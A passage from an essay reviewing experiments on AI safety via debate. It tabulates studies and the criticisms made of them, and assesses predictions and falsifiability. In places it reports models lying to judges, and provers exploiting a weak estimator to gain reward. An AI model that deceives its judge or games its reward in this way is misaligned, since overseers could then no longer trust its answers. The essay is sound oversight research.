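| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Null | Bowman, Barnes and Christiano: too few rounds | No known case, though Anthropic's 2023 gains also came from one round |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Null | Michael and colleagues: judges could skim the story | The reverse: Kenton and colleagues called hiding a text artificial |
| Michael and colleagues, people debating | Positive | A forum commenter: small sample, borderline significance | Partly: Parrish and colleagues claimed only to have found no clear effect |
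| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debating | Null | Michael and colleagues: the model argued badly | Yes: Khan's team agreed that models which lie badly may flatter debate |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden text | Positive | Greenblatt: one narrow kind of task | Yes: Bowman had said this of his group's null result |
| Khan and colleagues, no hidden text | Null | Valentine: a few weeks' work, no training | Yes: the MATS researchers admitted uneven effort behind their positive result |
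| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | Mostly null | Kenton and colleagues: two of the four judges unsuitable, none trained | Not in that study |
| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Mostly positive | A forum commenter: the critic was not trying to win | Yes: it applies equally to the pairs for which debate failed |

People have used most of these reasons both to explain failures and to criticise successes. Experimenters usually explained their own failures, while outsiders usually criticised the successes. Most research communities behave this way, but it becomes a problem if nobody later checks whether the excuses were valid.

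Blaming the single round of debate was reasonable in 2022, but that explanation looks weak now that model judges have gained so little from replies on the same stories. The judges' access to the story and the quotations they already had are stronger explanations. The quotations are more awkward for supporters of debate, because they suggest that the arguments themselves never helped the judges much. No one who blamed the single round appears to have publicly revised that view.

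Kenton and colleagues had sound reasons for giving little weight to two of their judges on the closed tasks, but those were the two that did worse with debate than alone. Greenblatt had expected GPT-3.5 to be too weak as well, and it was the only judge that clearly gained from debate on those tasks. Under his stricter standard, the study would have had no result on closed tasks that favoured debate over an unaided judge.

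In his talk, by contrast, Michael said that Kenton and colleagues "didn't get positive results", even though they found that debate beat consultancy on closed tasks, the same comparison that had made his own study a success. He also questioned Khan and colleagues' finding that consultancy got worse as consultants became more persuasive, which favoured debate. He objected that their model judge believed consultants about 90% of the time and was therefore far too easy to exploit.

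### What became of the two predictions

Christiano predicted in 2022 that debates with several turns could handle the QuALITY questions. Human judges later reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 88% with model debaters. Readers with unlimited time score about 90%, so the prediction looks largely right, though he never said what accuracy would count as handling the questions.

His reason for the claim has held up less well. He expected more turns to make debate work, but they do not appear to explain why it worked in later studies. Those studies also hid the story from judges, whereas he was commenting on an experiment in which judges could search it. Nobody has run long debates under those original conditions, so his exact claim remains untested.

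Valentine's proposed test of 2024 was whether GPT-4, given the same information as GPT-5, would judge more accurately after GPT-5's debates than unaided. No published experiment uses that pair of models. The nearest ones disagree:

- Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit, with earlier models.
- Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5-mini debate before GPT-5-nano, and the judge usually did as well or better when it saw only the answers.
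- Elasky and colleagues then found clear gains over a judge who saw only the answer in four of eight tests, but their critic had no incentive to win.
- Jiang and colleagues' judges scored about 30 points higher with debate than unaided.

Jiang and colleagues' result shows a weakness in Valentine's test. Debate easily passed the test as literally stated, but the debaters had already narrowed the options to two. A fair version would give the unaided judge the same two answers. The present evidence neither confirms nor refutes Valentine's prediction, and he has made no known public statement about how he interprets these results.

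### Whether debate can still fail a test

The originators have now changed the rules several times after something went wrong. Engineers also strengthen bridge designs after a collapse, and that doesn't make the designs unfalsifiable. The changes here also answered specific failures. The 2018 paper called its central claim an empirical question, Barnes's team looked for ways to break the game, and Irving and his co-authors responded with new rules and a precise statement of the conditions under which those rules should work. They also published the drawbacks and wrote that theory predicts the idea's failure, which they probably would not have done if they only wanted to protect it.

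The opposing argument is also strong. If older experiments tested superseded rules, and experiments with today's models don't test the conditions debate is meant for, then no result available now can count heavily against debate. The stability requirement makes this worse, because a failed debate can always be blamed on an unstable argument. The word "debate" also now covers a human contest over a short story, a single critique of a computer program, and a game of probability estimates, so a success for any one tends to improve the reputation of all.

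Prover-estimator debate at least gives developers a way to notice failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the reward an honest prover should receive, and say developers could tell whether training had succeeded by checking whether the prover's average reward falls below that level. This works only if the estimator is good, because a prover facing a poor one could get a high reward by lying. Guan and Hou's models did exploit their estimator's weaknesses. Developers would need to keep training the estimator against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward drops, a check that Buhl and colleagues suggest for a related purpose.

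UK AISI's list of open problems includes other questions whose answers could count against debate, such as whether small changes in people's answers overturn its conclusions in practice. But the list doesn't give a figure that would count as failure, and Buhl and colleagues concede that they do not know how small the systematic errors of human judges would have to be. By contrast, the OpenAI physics team had a 90% target and said openly that its debates did not work reliably.
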